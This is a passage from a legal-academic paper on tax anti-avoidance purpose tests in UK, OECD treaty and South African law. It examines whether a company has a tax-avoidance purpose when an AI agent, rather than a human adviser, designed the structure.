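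In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Newey accepted much of the company's legal case. In his view, a tribunal should concentrate on the people who decided for the borrower, and the aims of a wider scheme matter only so far as they shaped what those people intended. The company lost because its directors knew what the scheme was for. The company's purpose, in words he adapted from Lord Justice Nugee in BlackRock, was "to play the part that had been devised for it" and so obtain a tax advantage. He also let stand the finding that the company had no commercial purpose for the loan. Even if it had one, the interest would still have been wholly attributable to tax, because there would have been no loan without the scheme.

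Paragraph 51 of the Court of Appeal judgment sets out what Newey took from BlackRock, in six conclusions:

(i) A company's purposes in taking a loan are not necessarily those for which the group created it, or those of the wider scheme.

(ii) The purposes of the wider scheme may still bear on the company's purposes, depending on the facts.

(iii) A company has a tax avoidance purpose if it seeks to play its part in a scheme that its decision makers know was designed to secure a tax advantage.

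A company that is willing to join such a scheme regardless of what the scheme is for may well have an unallowable purpose, even if it does not understand the tax design. The intention of the scheme's promoters may be enough.

(v) Directors can have a tax purpose even though they believe, for other reasons, that the loan is in the company's interests.

(vi) A tribunal need not look only at how the company proposed to use the money.

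Conclusion (iv) goes furthest, because it allows for a tax purpose in a company whose directors never knew about the tax. It can be consistent with a subjective test, because someone who agrees to help with a plan, whatever it is for, has in a sense accepted its aims in advance. But Newey put it tentatively ("may well", "may suffice"), and he did not need it to decide the case, since the JTI directors all knew about the tax. It is also in some tension with his own statement that the focus should be on the intentions of the borrower's decision makers. Elliott and Glover (2024), in *Unallowable purpose and corporate groups*, read JTI as confirming that a tribunal must identify the subjective purpose of the company that is party to the loan.

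Later in 2024 the First-tier Tribunal applied these cases in *Syngenta Holdings Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC*, where the board had made some checks of its own. Syngenta Holdings, a new UK company, had bought other UK companies from within its group, partly with borrowed money. The decision records that the parties agreed nobody had bypassed or instructed the directors. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Unallowable purpose and debt pushdown arrangements*, the directors wanted to "play their part" in the group's plan, provided that the valuation was right and the company could pay the interest. The tribunal held that their objective was therefore the same as the group's. Syngenta later sought permission to appeal (*Syngenta Holdings Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC*, Upper Tribunal, 2025).

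### An AI agent in the adviser's place

None of these judgments considers what would happen if an AI agent, rather than Deloitte, had planned the LeTourneau purchase for Joy Global and produced the same nine steps. Under *Brebner*, an AI agent probably cannot hold an intention in law, since even a company, which is a legal person, can form one only through human beings. If so, the outcome would depend largely on what the directors knew and how they came to approve the loan.

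### The board knows that the plan is for tax

In the easiest case, the agent's report includes the tax calculation, and the directors understand that the UK company is in the plan to produce the saving. Under BlackRock, a tribunal can start by considering why the directors approved the loan. If they did so for tax reasons, it makes little difference who or what thought of the steps. The company might argue that conclusion (iii) doesn't apply because software without intentions cannot have "designed" anything to secure a tax advantage, but this argument should fail because the directors have their own reason for approving the loan.

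However, knowing that a loan will save tax does not by itself make saving tax a main purpose of the loan. The Kwik-Fit borrowers argued that they had merely known about their deductions and had not aimed at them. The tribunals rejected this because the whole purpose of the reorganisation was to gain a tax benefit for the group. A board that needs a loan anyway, and sees the tax relief as one line in the agent's cost table, has a much stronger case and resembles the ordinary borrower whom Falk wanted to protect.

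An agent could make this distinction harder to draw. Deloitte could have told the directors what the Cayman company was for, whereas an agent might report only that the nine-step plan had the lowest cost of the 400 it compared. The directors could still find out by asking what would change without the Cayman company. If the only change is a higher tax bill, they know the company is there to reduce tax.

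### The board adopts whatever the agent proposes

If the directors routinely approve the agent's plans without ever looking into the reasons, a tribunal would first have to decide whether they are still the relevant decision makers. If they signed on the instructions of the parent's treasurer, the treasurer's purpose may count instead. The agent cannot be the decision maker whose purpose counts, because it has no purpose in law. If the directors chose for themselves to follow the agent, they remain the decision makers, and conclusion (iv) becomes relevant.

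Often (iv) would apply without any extension to AI, because a human was promoting the scheme for tax reasons. That person may have told the agent to save tax, or read its output and passed it on because of the saving. An email like O'Brien's, about a saving of 13 times the fee, would be strong evidence.

The difficult case is where nobody had that aim. For example, the agent was told to arrange the purchase quickly, and it added the UK and Cayman companies while working on a problem with tax filings. The parent's staff forwarded the plan without noticing what those companies did, and the board signed it.

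The best argument for applying (iv) here starts from the premise that directors who will sign anything have accepted the plan's aims in advance, whether the planner was Deloitte or a piece of software. Anyone who reads the nine steps can see what the Cayman company achieves, so the scheme can have a tax function even if its designer had no intentions. Newey wrote only that the promoters' intention "may suffice", which leaves room for other proof of what a scheme is for. If (iv) did not apply, a group could avoid a tax purpose by replacing its advisers with an agent and making sure its directors asked no questions, which Parliament can hardly have wanted.

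The best argument against this is that (iv) works by attributing to the company an intention that somebody else has. If nobody has that intention, there is only a plan that saves tax and a company willing to carry it out. Under proposition (b), even an inevitable effect is not necessarily a purpose. Inferring the purpose from the steps alone would turn section 442 into an objective test of the scheme. Parliament legislated for schemes separately in 2015, when it added sections 455B to 455D, which concern the main purposes of "arrangements". In BlackRock, the Court of Appeal contrasted those sections with the test of the company's own purpose.

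The argument against is stronger on the present authorities. From *Brebner* onwards, judges have tied a company's purpose to what people intended, and a tentative remark that was not necessary to the court's decision is a weak reason to abandon that approach. But this leaves a gap only if nobody who instructed the agent, promoted its plan or approved the loan wanted the tax saving, and a tribunal may not readily believe that of a large corporate group with its own tax department.

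HMRC would also have an argument that does not depend on tax. Directors who approve everything the group's agent proposes may have no purpose except to do what the group wants. If that purpose is not among the company's own business or commercial purposes, it is unallowable, as in the Swiss Centre case. The company's best reply would be that it borrowed to buy a valuable business. LLC5 showed a commercial purpose of this general kind, but the company in JTI failed to. The directors' indifference would make such a purpose harder to show, because they could not say what they had thought the loan would achieve for the company.

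### The board hears only commercial reasons

In the last case the directors read the plan properly, question it and approve it for the reasons the agent gives. The agent might say that the UK business generates enough cash to repay the debt and that a UK company is quick to set up. The documents would support the directors, unlike in JTI, where Olsen gave similar reasons and the tribunal did not accept them because the documents contradicted him.

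Conclusion (iii) does not apply, because the directors do not know of any tax design. Conclusion (iv) does not obviously apply either, since they approved the plan for particular reasons and might have rejected it without them. They probably know that companies can usually deduct interest, but under BlackRock that knowledge alone does not give the company a tax purpose. On these facts the company should normally keep its deduction, even if the agent chose the UK because of tax.

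The result would probably be the same if a human adviser had kept the tax motive from the board, so an AI agent does not create this gap. But it does make the gap more likely to arise without anyone meaning to hide the motive. When O'Brien's colleague had the matrix taken out of the board papers, he left an email behind, and the tribunal drew the obvious inference. An agent that writes a summary for directors may leave tax out because nobody asked it to cover tax, and then there is no such email.

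The directors' review has to be genuine, though. Syngenta's board checked the price and the company's ability to pay interest, but the company still lost because the directors otherwise wanted to carry out their part of the group's plan. A board that checks an agent's arithmetic and trusts the rest would have adopted the group's purpose in much the same way, and the tribunal would have to find out whether anyone in the group had wanted the tax saving.

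## The OECD principal purpose test, step by step

A tax authority applying the principal purpose test (PPT) can consider the aims of everyone who helped to set up the arrangement. A group is therefore less protected when the directors of one company knew nothing about the tax design than it is under the UK rule on company borrowing, where their ignorance may allow the group to keep its deduction. The PPT also has an exception for benefits that the treaty partners meant to give, which doesn't depend on what the taxpayer wanted.

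### Where the test comes from

The PPT came out of the OECD and G20's project on base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS). Action 6 dealt with treaty abuse, and its 2015 final report contained the test and a draft commentary. Negotiators adopted the Multilateral Instrument, with the PPT in Article 7, on 24 November 2016. The OECD (2017) added the test to its Model as Article 29(9) a year later, and the instrument came into force on 1 July 2018. By October 2024, more than 100 countries had signed the instrument and it covered about 1,950 treaties, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Courts Worldwide Diverge in Applying the Principal Purpose Test* (2024).

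The OECD explains each article of the Model in a Commentary. The UN Tax Committee adopted the PPT for its model treaty and reproduced this Commentary, so the examples of the new plant and of the loan exchanged for promissory notes originally came from the OECD. English courts give the Commentary as much weight as its reasoning deserves. When the OECD (2025) last updated the Model, it left the guidance on purposes unchanged.

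### The text in order

The rule has a purpose limb and an exception. Under the purpose limb, a state refuses a benefit if it is "reasonable to conclude", from all the relevant facts and circumstances, that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement that led to it. The state still grants the benefit if someone establishes that doing so accords with the object and purpose of the treaty provisions, which is the exception.

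Benefits include any limit the treaty places on tax in the state where the income arises, such as a lower rate, an exemption or a refund. They also include relief from double taxation and the treaty's protection against discrimination. In the loan example, the benefit is the cut in withholding tax from 15% to zero.

The OECD defines "arrangement or transaction" broadly, to include any agreement, understanding or scheme, even an unenforceable one. The term also covers setting up, buying or maintaining the company that receives the income, and steps as small as holding board meetings in another country so that the company can claim to have moved there. The test could therefore apply even if an AI agent only rescheduled those meetings.

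The arrangement need only lead to the benefit "directly or indirectly". In the OECD's example, a parent buys a company and acquires with it an existing loan to that company at 4% interest, so the loan has sound commercial origins. Interest paid to the parent is taxed at 25%, while interest paid to another subsidiary is untaxed. The parent transfers the loan to that subsidiary in return for promissory notes paying 3.9%. The subsidiary could truthfully say that the loan exists for business reasons, but the benefit results indirectly from the transfer, so the purpose of the transfer matters too. If an agent's plan has many steps, a good commercial reason for one of them doesn't protect the rest.

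To reach a "reasonable" conclusion, the authority must weigh all the evidence and consider other explanations of the events. The taxpayer cannot rebut that conclusion merely by asserting that the treaty played no part. The authority usually cannot infer a purpose from effects alone, but the OECD allows it to conclude that obtaining the treaty benefit was a principal purpose if that benefit is the only reasonable explanation for the arrangement.

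Obtaining a treaty benefit is not a "principal" purpose if the benefit was not a principal consideration and would not have justified any arrangement that led to it. An arrangement closely tied to a core commercial activity will probably pass, as long as nobody chose its form to get the treaty benefit. A taxpayer cannot avoid the test by spreading a tax purpose over many treaties. In one of the OECD's examples, an investor buys bonds from many countries through a financial institution to use all of that institution's treaties, and cannot then argue that the benefit from each treaty was a minor consideration. A taxpayer also cannot argue that its aim was to avoid a domestic tax and that the treaty benefit was a by-product.

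The exception can apply even to an openly tax-driven transaction. Suppose a company has owned 24% of a foreign company for five years. A new treaty gives a lower tax rate on dividends to companies that own at least 25%, and the company buys another 1% mainly to get that rate. The OECD accepts that getting the lower rate is clearly a principal purpose of the purchase. The company still keeps the benefit, because the states chose an arbitrary threshold and the company genuinely increased its holding to reach it.

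### Whose aims count

The treaty text refers only to the purposes of the arrangement, but the Commentary's objective analysis covers the aims of everyone involved in putting it in place or who is a party to it. If a tax manager at the parent company wanted the treaty rate, the tax authority can consider his aim without first showing that the subsidiary's directors shared it.

An AI agent is probably not one of these persons. The Model defines "person" to include individuals, companies and other bodies of persons, and a program is none of these. According to the OECD, India, Nigeria and South Africa reserve the right to include only entities that their tax laws treat as taxable units. Even if the Commentary uses the word in its everyday sense, people do not ordinarily call software a person. The authority therefore does not analyse the agent's "aims", but it can still consider the agent's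 calculations and choices, which are among the relevant facts.

The deployer is clearly such a person. In the loan example, the parent deploys the agent, supplies the money and owns the subsidiary, and the staff who wrote the instruction or approved the plan helped to put the arrangement in place. The subsidiary and the borrower count as parties. The borrower may have a tax aim of its own, because many loan contracts require the borrower to pay extra if withholding tax reduces what the lender receives. Under such a contract, the borrower would bear the €750,000 a year, and its finance director might be the person who wanted to avoid it.

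For the developer, the answer depends on how closely it worked on the arrangement. A company that sold the parent a general-purpose agent did no more to put this loan in place than the maker of the parent's spreadsheet software. But a developer that configures the agent for the client, supplies it with a library of treaty routes and takes a share of the tax saved is doing much the same work as a tax adviser. An adviser who designs an arrangement is plausibly "involved in putting it in place" without being a party to it. These are inferences from the Commentary's wording, which the OECD wrote with human advisers in mind.

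### Does the purpose limb require a human intention?

Lang (2020), in *The Signalling Function of Article 29(9) of the OECD Model*, treats the purpose limb as a subjective requirement. He argues that an objective analysis should still lead to a conclusion about what the acting individuals intended. The authority has to reason from outward facts only because nobody can verify a person's true motives. Danon (2018) also connects the PPT with intention. He contrasts it with a broad reading of "beneficial owner" (the real owner of the income for treaty purposes) that ignores the taxpayer's intention, and finds that the two analyses do not fully overlap.

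The OECD Commentary as a whole fits Lang's reading better than the rival one, on which the arrangement itself has the purpose and the authority doesn't need to find anyone's intention. The treaty text supports the rival reading, because it refers to the purposes "of any arrangement or transaction" and names nobody who must hold them. So does the OECD's short cut, which an authority can apply by looking at the structure alone. But the OECD also asks for an analysis of people's aims, which it would hardly have done if those aims were irrelevant. And it says that reviewing an arrangement's effects is not normally enough to find its purpose, though it would be if the purpose were simply whatever the arrangement is good for.

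The two readings give the same answer whenever somebody wanted the benefit, but they can differ when no human designed the arrangement. Suppose the treasury agent is told only to pay out the loan quickly. It forms a new subsidiary in the treaty state to avoid the two-week filing for taxed payments, and the parent's staff sign the papers without asking what the subsidiary is for. The treaty exemption is the only reasonable explanation for this company, because even the time saved comes from the exemption. If the test concerns the arrangement alone, that explanation is enough to meet it.

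If the test concerns human intention, the authority can infer that intention from the same facts, since people rarely form such companies for any other reason. The group can try to rebut the inference by showing that none of the people involved wanted the exemption or even noticed it. If the group succeeds, the purpose limb is not satisfied.

Lang's main argument makes this gap less important. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already requires everyone to interpret a treaty in the light of its object and purpose, and he asks why that should matter only when the taxpayer had a tax purpose. He writes that it would be peculiar if a taxpayer could keep a benefit completely incompatible with a treaty provision merely because it had successfully rebutted the accusation of seeking that benefit. He concludes that the PPT has only a "signalling function". It reminds authorities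 and courts to establish the facts carefully and interpret the treaty purposively, but any refusal of a benefit has to be based on interpreting the provision that grants the benefit. On this view, a court could interpret the treaty's interest article to refuse the exemption in the filing example, whether or not any human intended to use the exemption.

He also has a practical objection to letting the purpose limb decide cases. An arrangement can have several principal purposes, and the authority only has to reasonably conclude that one of them was a tax purpose. He thinks a taxpayer would then have hardly any chance of disproving it.

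There are good reasons to doubt that the PPT is only a reminder. It begins with "Notwithstanding the other provisions of this Convention" and provides that a benefit "shall not be granted", which is the language of an independent rule. The Commentary also includes an optional paragraph that lets an authority restore all or part of a benefit denied under the PPT, which seems to presuppose that the PPT itself removes benefits. Lang replies that the paragraph isn't part of the Model, and that a finance ministry could use it to correct a local tax office that had interpreted the treaty too aggressively.

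The OECD's 2014 guidance, which the Court of Appeal quotes in the Burlington case, gives some support to both sides. It recorded that some states already disregarded abusive transactions just by interpreting their treaties properly. But its guiding principle for refusing benefits required both a main purpose of securing a better tax position and a conflict with the object and purpose of the provisions. The PPT developed from that principle, so a deployer has a strong argument that the authority must satisfy the purpose limb before it refuses benefits.

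### Why the exception needs no mind

A tribunal applies the exception by comparing what the treaty partners wanted a provision to achieve with what would happen if the taxpayer received the benefit. This comparison does not depend on the designer's state of mind.

In one of the OECD's examples, a builder wins a contract for a power plant that will take 22 months to build. Under the Model, a state may tax a foreign builder's profits only if the building site lasts more than 12 months. The builder splits the work into two 11-month contracts and gives the second to a new subsidiary. The OECD would refuse the benefit, because the time limit would otherwise be meaningless. Suppose an AI agent splits the project the same way while trying to balance workloads between two teams. A tribunal deciding whether the result is compatible with the time limit will find that allowing the benefit makes the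 limit just as meaningless.

The exception can also apply when an agent has an explicit tax goal. An agent told to reduce the tax on dividends might buy the extra 1% of shares its company needs to reach the 25% threshold. The company would keep the lower rate for the same reason that a company with a human planner would.

Having staff can still matter as evidence that a company runs a real business. In another example, a group sets up a regional service company in a state partly because of that state's good tax treaties. The OECD would normally allow the treaty benefits, but it assumes that the company runs a real business through its own personnel in that state. If an AI agent on servers elsewhere did nearly all of the company's work, the group would find it harder to rely on this example.

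### Burlington's purchase of a Lehman claim

The Burlington case concerned interest arising from the collapse of Lehman Brothers. The bank's London company went into administration in September 2008 and turned out to have more than enough money for its creditors, who could therefore claim interest for the years they had waited. One creditor, a Cayman Islands company in liquidation called SICL, had received its principal of about £142 million and was waiting for about £90 million of interest. If the courts confirmed that UK withholding tax applied, SICL would permanently lose 20% of that interest. In February 2018 its liquidators hired a broker to sell what remained of the claim. Burlington Loan Management bought it. Burlington was an Irish company that had acquired interests in 443 Lehman claims and could rely on the exemption for interest in the UK-Ireland treaty.

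Burlington paid £83.55 million, of which SICL received £82.4 million and the broker kept £1.15 million. In July 2018 the administrators paid Burlington £72.6 million of the £90.7 million interest and withheld £18.1 million in tax, which went to HMRC. If Burlington could reclaim the tax, it would make a profit of about £7.15 million. If it couldn't, it would lose about £11 million. SICL received about £9.8 million more than if it had kept the claim. The gains of the seller, the broker and the buyer add up to the £18.1 million of tax, and HMRC regarded the deal as a way to share that money at its expense.

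The treaty denied the exemption if a main purpose of anyone concerned with the assignment was "to take advantage of" the interest article. HMRC argued that Burlington had such a purpose because the deal made no economic sense without the exemption. Burlington answered that it only wanted a profit. The lower tribunals agreed with Burlington, and the First-tier Tribunal called the exemption "merely part of the scenery". HMRC objected that the clause would hardly ever apply if a profit motive were enough to avoid it, because nearly every commercial transaction aims at a profit, including those done for tax reasons.

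Two older cases took different approaches. In *Fisher v HMRC* (2021), a family had moved its telephone betting business to Gibraltar, where betting duty was much lower, because it could not otherwise compete. The Court of Appeal refused to separate the aim of saving the business from the aim of avoiding the duty. In *IRC v Kleinwort Benson*, from the 1960s, a bank had bought debentures at a price that made sense only because of how the tax system treated dealers in securities. Mr Justice Cross thought it an abuse of language to say that the bank's object was a tax advantage.

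Lord Justice Snowden found these cases hard to reconcile and didn't choose between them. He assumed in HMRC's favour that reclaiming the tax was one of Burlington's main purposes. HMRC still lost, because he held that "to take advantage of" the article means obtaining its benefit in a way contrary to the object and purpose of the treaty. HMRC had argued that the phrase means only obtaining the benefit, but on that reading the treaty would defeat itself.

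Burlington had not done that. It was an established Irish business that bought the claim on its own account, at arm's length from the seller, and the treaty partners wanted to encourage such movements of capital. HMRC would have collected more tax if SICL had kept the claim, but this made no difference because maximising UK revenue is not part of the article's purpose. The court also rejected Burlington's argument that the clause covered only artificial transactions, but Snowden added that artificial steps remain highly relevant because they may indicate a purpose that conflicts with the treaty.

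He relied on *Vietjet Aviation v FW Aviation* (2025), a commercial dispute over aircraft loans. The loan documents allowed transfers only to a lender that benefited from a tax treaty with Japan. Vietjet, the airline, argued that the new lender did not qualify because its owners had incorporated it in England to use the UK-Japan treaty. Lord Justice Popplewell rejected this argument, holding that an almost identical clause in that treaty applied only to abusive conduct.

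The seller's position in Burlington is closer to that of a company that relies on an AI agent. SICL's liquidators knew that some buyers would not bear the tax and would pay more for the claim. They did not know or care why a buyer would not bear it. The buyer might, for example, have had UK losses or been covered by a treaty with some other country. The Court of Appeal agreed that the liquidators had no purpose of taking advantage of the Irish article, even though they profited from it. Treasury staff know about as little if they accept an agent's cheapest route without asking why it is cheap. The comparison is limited, though, because SICL sold its claim outright to a stranger, whereas the parent in the loan example gets the interest back through its own subsidiary. The Irish clause also required a subjective purpose, but under the PPT the authority may draw a reasonable conclusion from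 all the facts.

In late July 2026, it was still unclear whether HMRC would try to appeal to the Supreme Court (Singh, 2026, *HMRC's appeal dismissed*).

### The Irish clause compared with the PPT

The PPT has since replaced the clause the court interpreted, according to KPMG's *Treaty relief and purpose tests*. Its wording differs enough that the decision in Burlington's favour does not automatically apply to it.

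| Point | Old UK-Ireland clause | PPT |
|---|---|---|
| Whose purpose | "any person concerned" with creating or assigning the debt | The arrangement, with an analysis of the aims of all persons involved |
| How to find it | Subjectively, from all the evidence | By a reasonable conclusion from all the facts |
| Helping someone else to get the benefit | Not covered, according to the First-tier Tribunal | Covered, in the OECD's example of the transferred loan |
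| Object and purpose | Part of what "take advantage of" means | A separate exception that someone must establish |

The PPT refers to "obtaining" a benefit, which is how HMRC wanted to read the Irish clause. Lady Justice Falk left open whether that clause could have applied to Burlington without the words "take advantage of". Under the PPT, Burlington would therefore face a real risk of being caught by the purpose limb, because the purchase would have lost money without the exemption. It should still succeed under the exception, since the court found that its reliance on the treaty was entirely in accord with the treaty's objects.

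Ropes & Gray's *Court of Appeal delivers clarity* suggests that the UK courts' approach may influence how other countries interpret the PPT. The influence may be weaker on the purpose limb than on the exception, because both Falk and Snowden doubted that English cases on domestic tax rules should settle the meaning of "main purpose" in a treaty based on an international template. Their doubt also makes it less safe to apply the English case law on directors' intentions to an AI agent's treaty planning.

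### Decisions on the PPT itself

Tribunals have only begun to apply the PPT. Bennett Jones' *Jared Mackey and Wade Ritchie Analyze the SC Lowy Case* (2025) says a ruling by India's Income Tax Appellate Tribunal in Delhi is understood to be the world's first on the test. SC Lowy was a Luxembourg company formed in 2015, and its parent and ultimate owner were both registered in the Cayman Islands (Mondaq's *ITAT ruling in the case of SC Lowy*). The Indian tax authority argued that the company had no commercial reason to be in Luxembourg and that its certificate of tax residence was not sufficient proof, according to EY's *Delhi ITAT rules on principal purpose test* (2025).

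The tribunal allowed the treaty benefits. According to Taxsutra's *ITAT* (2025), it found that obtaining them was not the principal purpose of forming the company. The tribunal also thought that the authority needed cogent and convincing evidence to go behind the residence certificate. This standard is more demanding than the "reasonable" conclusion in the treaty text. The tribunal drew it partly from an earlier Delhi judgment about residence certificates under the India-Mauritius treaty, so other countries may not follow it.

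A second line of Indian cases concerns whether the PPT applies in India at all. On 13 August 2025 the tribunal in Mumbai held that the tax authority could not invoke it until the government had issued a separate notification bringing the Multilateral Instrument's changes into domestic law (BDO's *Government notification is required to give effect to the MLI provisions*). Saraf and Partners' *Non-enforceability of Multilateral Instrument for Tax Treaty benefit denial without valid notification* describes a Mumbai ruling on the same point in favour of an Irish company with leases to an Indian airline. This may well be the same case. Bloomberg Law's *India Ruling Reinforces Limits on Tax Agency’s Treaty Actions* (2025) reports a similar result for Ireland-based companies. The notification requirement does not help determine whose aims count under the PPT.

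### The loan under the PPT

In the loan example, the route through the treaty state saves €750,000 of withholding tax a year and costs €120,000 to run. The result under the purpose limb may differ with each version of the instruction.

If the staff told the agent to cut the withholding tax, they wanted the treaty benefit, and the authority can refuse it on either reading of the purpose limb. If they told the agent to minimise the after-tax cost of funding, the authority still has a strong case, because the staff chose a target that included tax. Without the treaty, the subsidiary would only add cost, so only the tax saving would have justified using it. On Lang's reading of the limb, the group could reply that its staff intended only cheap funding and never thought about treaties. The strength of that reply depends on how much can be inferred about the staff's intentions from their choice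 of a target that includes tax.

If the target was speed and the agent picked a subsidiary because it already had a bank account and loan documents, the choice has a reasonable explanation other than the treaty. Nobody sought the treaty benefit, and an observer of the arrangement need not conclude that tax was a principal purpose. If the group can prove these facts, it should pass the purpose limb on both readings.

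The arrangement may not stay safe for the life of the loan. Once the borrower has its money, speed is no longer a reason to keep the loan with the subsidiary. Suppose a finance director compares the routes a year later and leaves the loan where it is because of the €630,000. Maintaining a company that receives the income can itself be an arrangement, so the authority could examine the purpose of that decision separately. One of the OECD's examples partly helps the group. In it, another group buys a holding company for business reasons, and only afterwards considers the company's treaties and decides to leave assets in it. The OECD does not count this later review of the treaties as a purpose of the purchase, but it doesn't discuss whether the decision to leave the assets there has its own purpose.

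The exception is likely to fail in every version, because the instruction does not change where the money goes. A parent without treaty protection keeps the economic interest in the loan and receives the interest payments through a company it controls. OECD guidance on such "conduit" companies treats this as an improper use of a treaty, and the Court of Appeal contrasted it with Burlington's purchase from an unrelated seller. The group might do better if the subsidiary were a real finance business that bore its own risks and had staff who made its lending decisions, but a company that costs €120,000 a year to run probably isn't one.

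If the authority refuses the benefit, the group pays the €750,000 on top of the €120,000 it spent on the subsidiary. It keeps €4.13 million a year, compared with €4.25 million if the parent had lent directly. If the speed version passes the purpose limb, the group keeps €4.88 million, even though the treaty partners probably would not have wanted this. Only an interpretation of the interest article like Lang's, or some other anti-avoidance rule, could then remove the saving.

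## Domestic rules that judge the purpose of the arrangement objectively

If a treaty's purpose test is not met, a tax authority may still be able to apply its domestic general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR). Under several GAARs, the test is the purpose the arrangement appears to have, regardless of what its participants were thinking. In the leading recent case, decided in April 2026, South Africa's Constitutional Court upheld tax assessments on Absa, a bank that said it had known nothing of the steps that saved the tax.

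### Absa's preference shares

South Africa's GAAR, sections 80A to 80L of the Income Tax Act, replaced section 103(1) in 2006. Werksmans' *The Bogeyman that is the GAAR* (2026) sets out the rule's four requirements: there must be an arrangement, it must produce a tax benefit, its "sole or main purpose" must be to obtain that benefit, and it must have at least one "tainted" element, such as abnormal steps. The revenue service, SARS, has to prove the arrangement, the tax benefit and the tainted element. Section 80G then presumes the tax purpose unless the taxpayer rebuts it.

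The tax practitioner Warneke, in *The ABSA case*, gives a full account of where Absa's money went:

1. Between 2011 and 2015, Absa and a subsidiary paid R1.9 billion for preference shares (shares with a prior right to dividends) in a company called PSIC3.
2. PSIC3 bought preference shares in a second company, PSIC4.
3. PSIC4 put the money into the Delta 1 Trust, which was outside South Africa.
4. The trust lent it to Macquarie Securities South Africa, part of the financial group that had introduced Absa to the investment.
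5. Macquarie Securities paid interest to the trust, which used it to acquire interest on Brazilian government bonds.
6. The trust distributed the Brazilian income to PSIC4. It then travelled up through PSIC3 to Absa as dividends.

Step 5 saved tax because PSIC4 would have owed tax on the South African interest if it had received it, while a treaty with Brazil exempted the bond interest. If Macquarie Securities paid R100 million, for example, tax at the 28% company rate of those years would have left PSIC4 with R72 million for dividends. With the swap, it had the full R100 million. Dividends were exempt in Absa's hands either way, but the swap made a higher yield possible.

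Absa said it believed the arrangements securing its investment were with Macquarie Securities, and that it did not know the money had gone on to PSIC4 and the trust. SARS taxed its dividends for 2014 to 2018 as if they were interest. Absa asked the courts to set the assessments aside, arguing that it was not a "party" to an arrangement it did not know about and that any tax benefit belonged to someone else. The High Court agreed in 2021. The Supreme Court of Appeal reversed that decision because it thought the High Court should not have heard the case, and the Constitutional Court then took up both questions.

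### What the majority held

Absa lost by nine votes to one. Webber Wentzel's *When ignorance is no defence and tax benefit need not be obtained* calls the judgment the first interpretation of the 2006 rules by a court at this level.

Justice Majiedt, for the majority, held that the purpose enquiry is objective. He relied partly on section 80G, under which the taxpayer must show that tax was not the sole or main purpose, "reasonably considered in the light of the relevant facts and circumstances". According to ENS's *Looking Beyond The Headline* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the judgment, he read those words to mean that the court should look to the facts rather than the taxpayer's stated intent. He called this a "fundamental change" from section 103(1), which the courts had applied subjectively.

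The majority did not have to apply this approach to disputed evidence, because Absa had not contested that the steps further down the chain were an impermissible avoidance arrangement. Nobody therefore had to examine what Macquarie's staff were trying to do.

Absa's ignorance mattered mainly to the first ground. The statute defines a party as anyone who "participates or takes part" in an arrangement. According to the Constitutional Court's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026), which is not binding, the majority asked whether the taxpayer's conduct, viewed objectively, formed part of the chain of transactions. Absa's did, because the later steps could not have happened without its capital. The majority also feared that a knowledge requirement would encourage promoters to keep investors uninformed.

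That concern could justify a narrower rule. Warneke points out that SARS never accused Absa of wilful blindness, and he would have required either knowledge of the steps or a deliberate refusal to find out about them. IBFD's *South Africa's Constitutional Court Rules Ignorance Does Not Preclude Application of GAAR* states the holding more cautiously than some commentators do, as covering a taxpayer that knowingly participated in an integral part of the arrangement. Absa did at least know that it was buying preference shares.

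On the second ground, the majority compared the actual transaction with the same transaction without its avoidance features. It thought that, without the swap and the conduit steps, Absa had in substance made a loan and earned taxable interest, so the exemption was Absa's benefit. It added that SARS could adjust the tax of "any party" to the arrangement, even one that had obtained no tax benefit.

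### The dissent

Justice Rogers thought that nobody can take part in an arrangement without knowing of it and intending to participate. Absa had subscribed for shares and obtained some protective rights, but it did not know about Macquarie's swap. Justice Rogers would also have removed only the swap from the comparison. Without the swap, PSIC4 would have paid tax on the interest, and Absa would still have received exempt dividends, though presumably smaller ones. On this view, the trust and PSIC4 obtained the tax benefit, while Absa made an ordinary commercial gain from somebody else's tax position.

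The dissent is persuasive on the benefit, since companies often choose preference shares over loans and the majority gives no strong reason for treating that choice as part of the avoidance. Rogers also warned that the majority's reasoning could reach shareholders of a listed company that pays higher dividends because of its own tax planning. The majority acknowledged the risk of overreach and left it to later cases.

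For a company that deploys an AI agent, much depends on whether its staff knew of the steps in the arrangement. If they sign the documents that create a subsidiary and move a loan into it, Rogers's test would probably treat the company as a party, because they know of the arrangement and intend to take part, even if they don't understand its tax result. If the agent forms the subsidiary and moves the money unsupervised, the company looks more like Absa, and only the majority's test clearly covers it. Even then, the company might have trouble denying knowledge of what its own system did, a difficulty Absa did not face.

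### Does an objective purpose collapse into effect?

The most serious objection to the majority's approach comes from an older South African case, *Secretary for Inland Revenue v Gallagher* (1978). The Appellate Division, then the country's highest court, had to interpret "purpose" in section 103(1). It understood an objective test to be about a scheme's effect, and a subjective test to be about what the people carrying out the scheme mean to achieve. The section mentioned effect and purpose separately, which the court thought virtually ruled out an objective reading of purpose.

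The Absa majority quoted this passage in a footnote. ENS uses it to argue against a purely objective test under the present law. The tax-benefit requirement already covers the arrangement's effect, so if a court also infers purpose from the arrangement, the purpose requirement becomes redundant. ENS concludes that the enquiry must still consider what the parties intended, tested against the facts. A 2005 discussion paper that preceded the new rules supports this, saying that the reform was meant to have a taxpayer's explanation "rigorously tested" against the circumstances, not to exclude it. Warneke adds that it is hard to see how a taxpayer could bear the burden of proving something wholly objective.

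As with the PPT, whether purpose means only effect matters most for a plan whose tax feature no person noticed. If it does, the plan still has a tax purpose, and the deployer can avoid the rule only if one of its other requirements is not met.

The best reply so far comes from Francis (2026), a judge of the Tax Court in Cape Town who applied the Absa judgment in July. Seven companies owned most of a self-storage business that a property group wanted to buy. An ordinary sale of their shares would have attracted capital gains tax, so the sellers' advisers proposed a different route. The business declared a dividend of about R274.7 million and paid it with the R280.3 million that the buyer spent on new shares, which gave the buyer 99.99% of the business. The sellers then sold their original shares, now almost worthless, for R1,000. Dividends between the companies were exempt, and the share sale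 produced practically no gain to tax.

The sellers argued that no evidence of good faith could rebut section 80G's presumption if the test was objective. Francis answered that the presumption determines who has to prove the purpose and does not change what purpose means. A taxpayer can rebut it with objective evidence, for example that an independent third party required the structure for its own reasons, or that the suspect feature served a substantial commercial function that an ordinary transaction would not have served.

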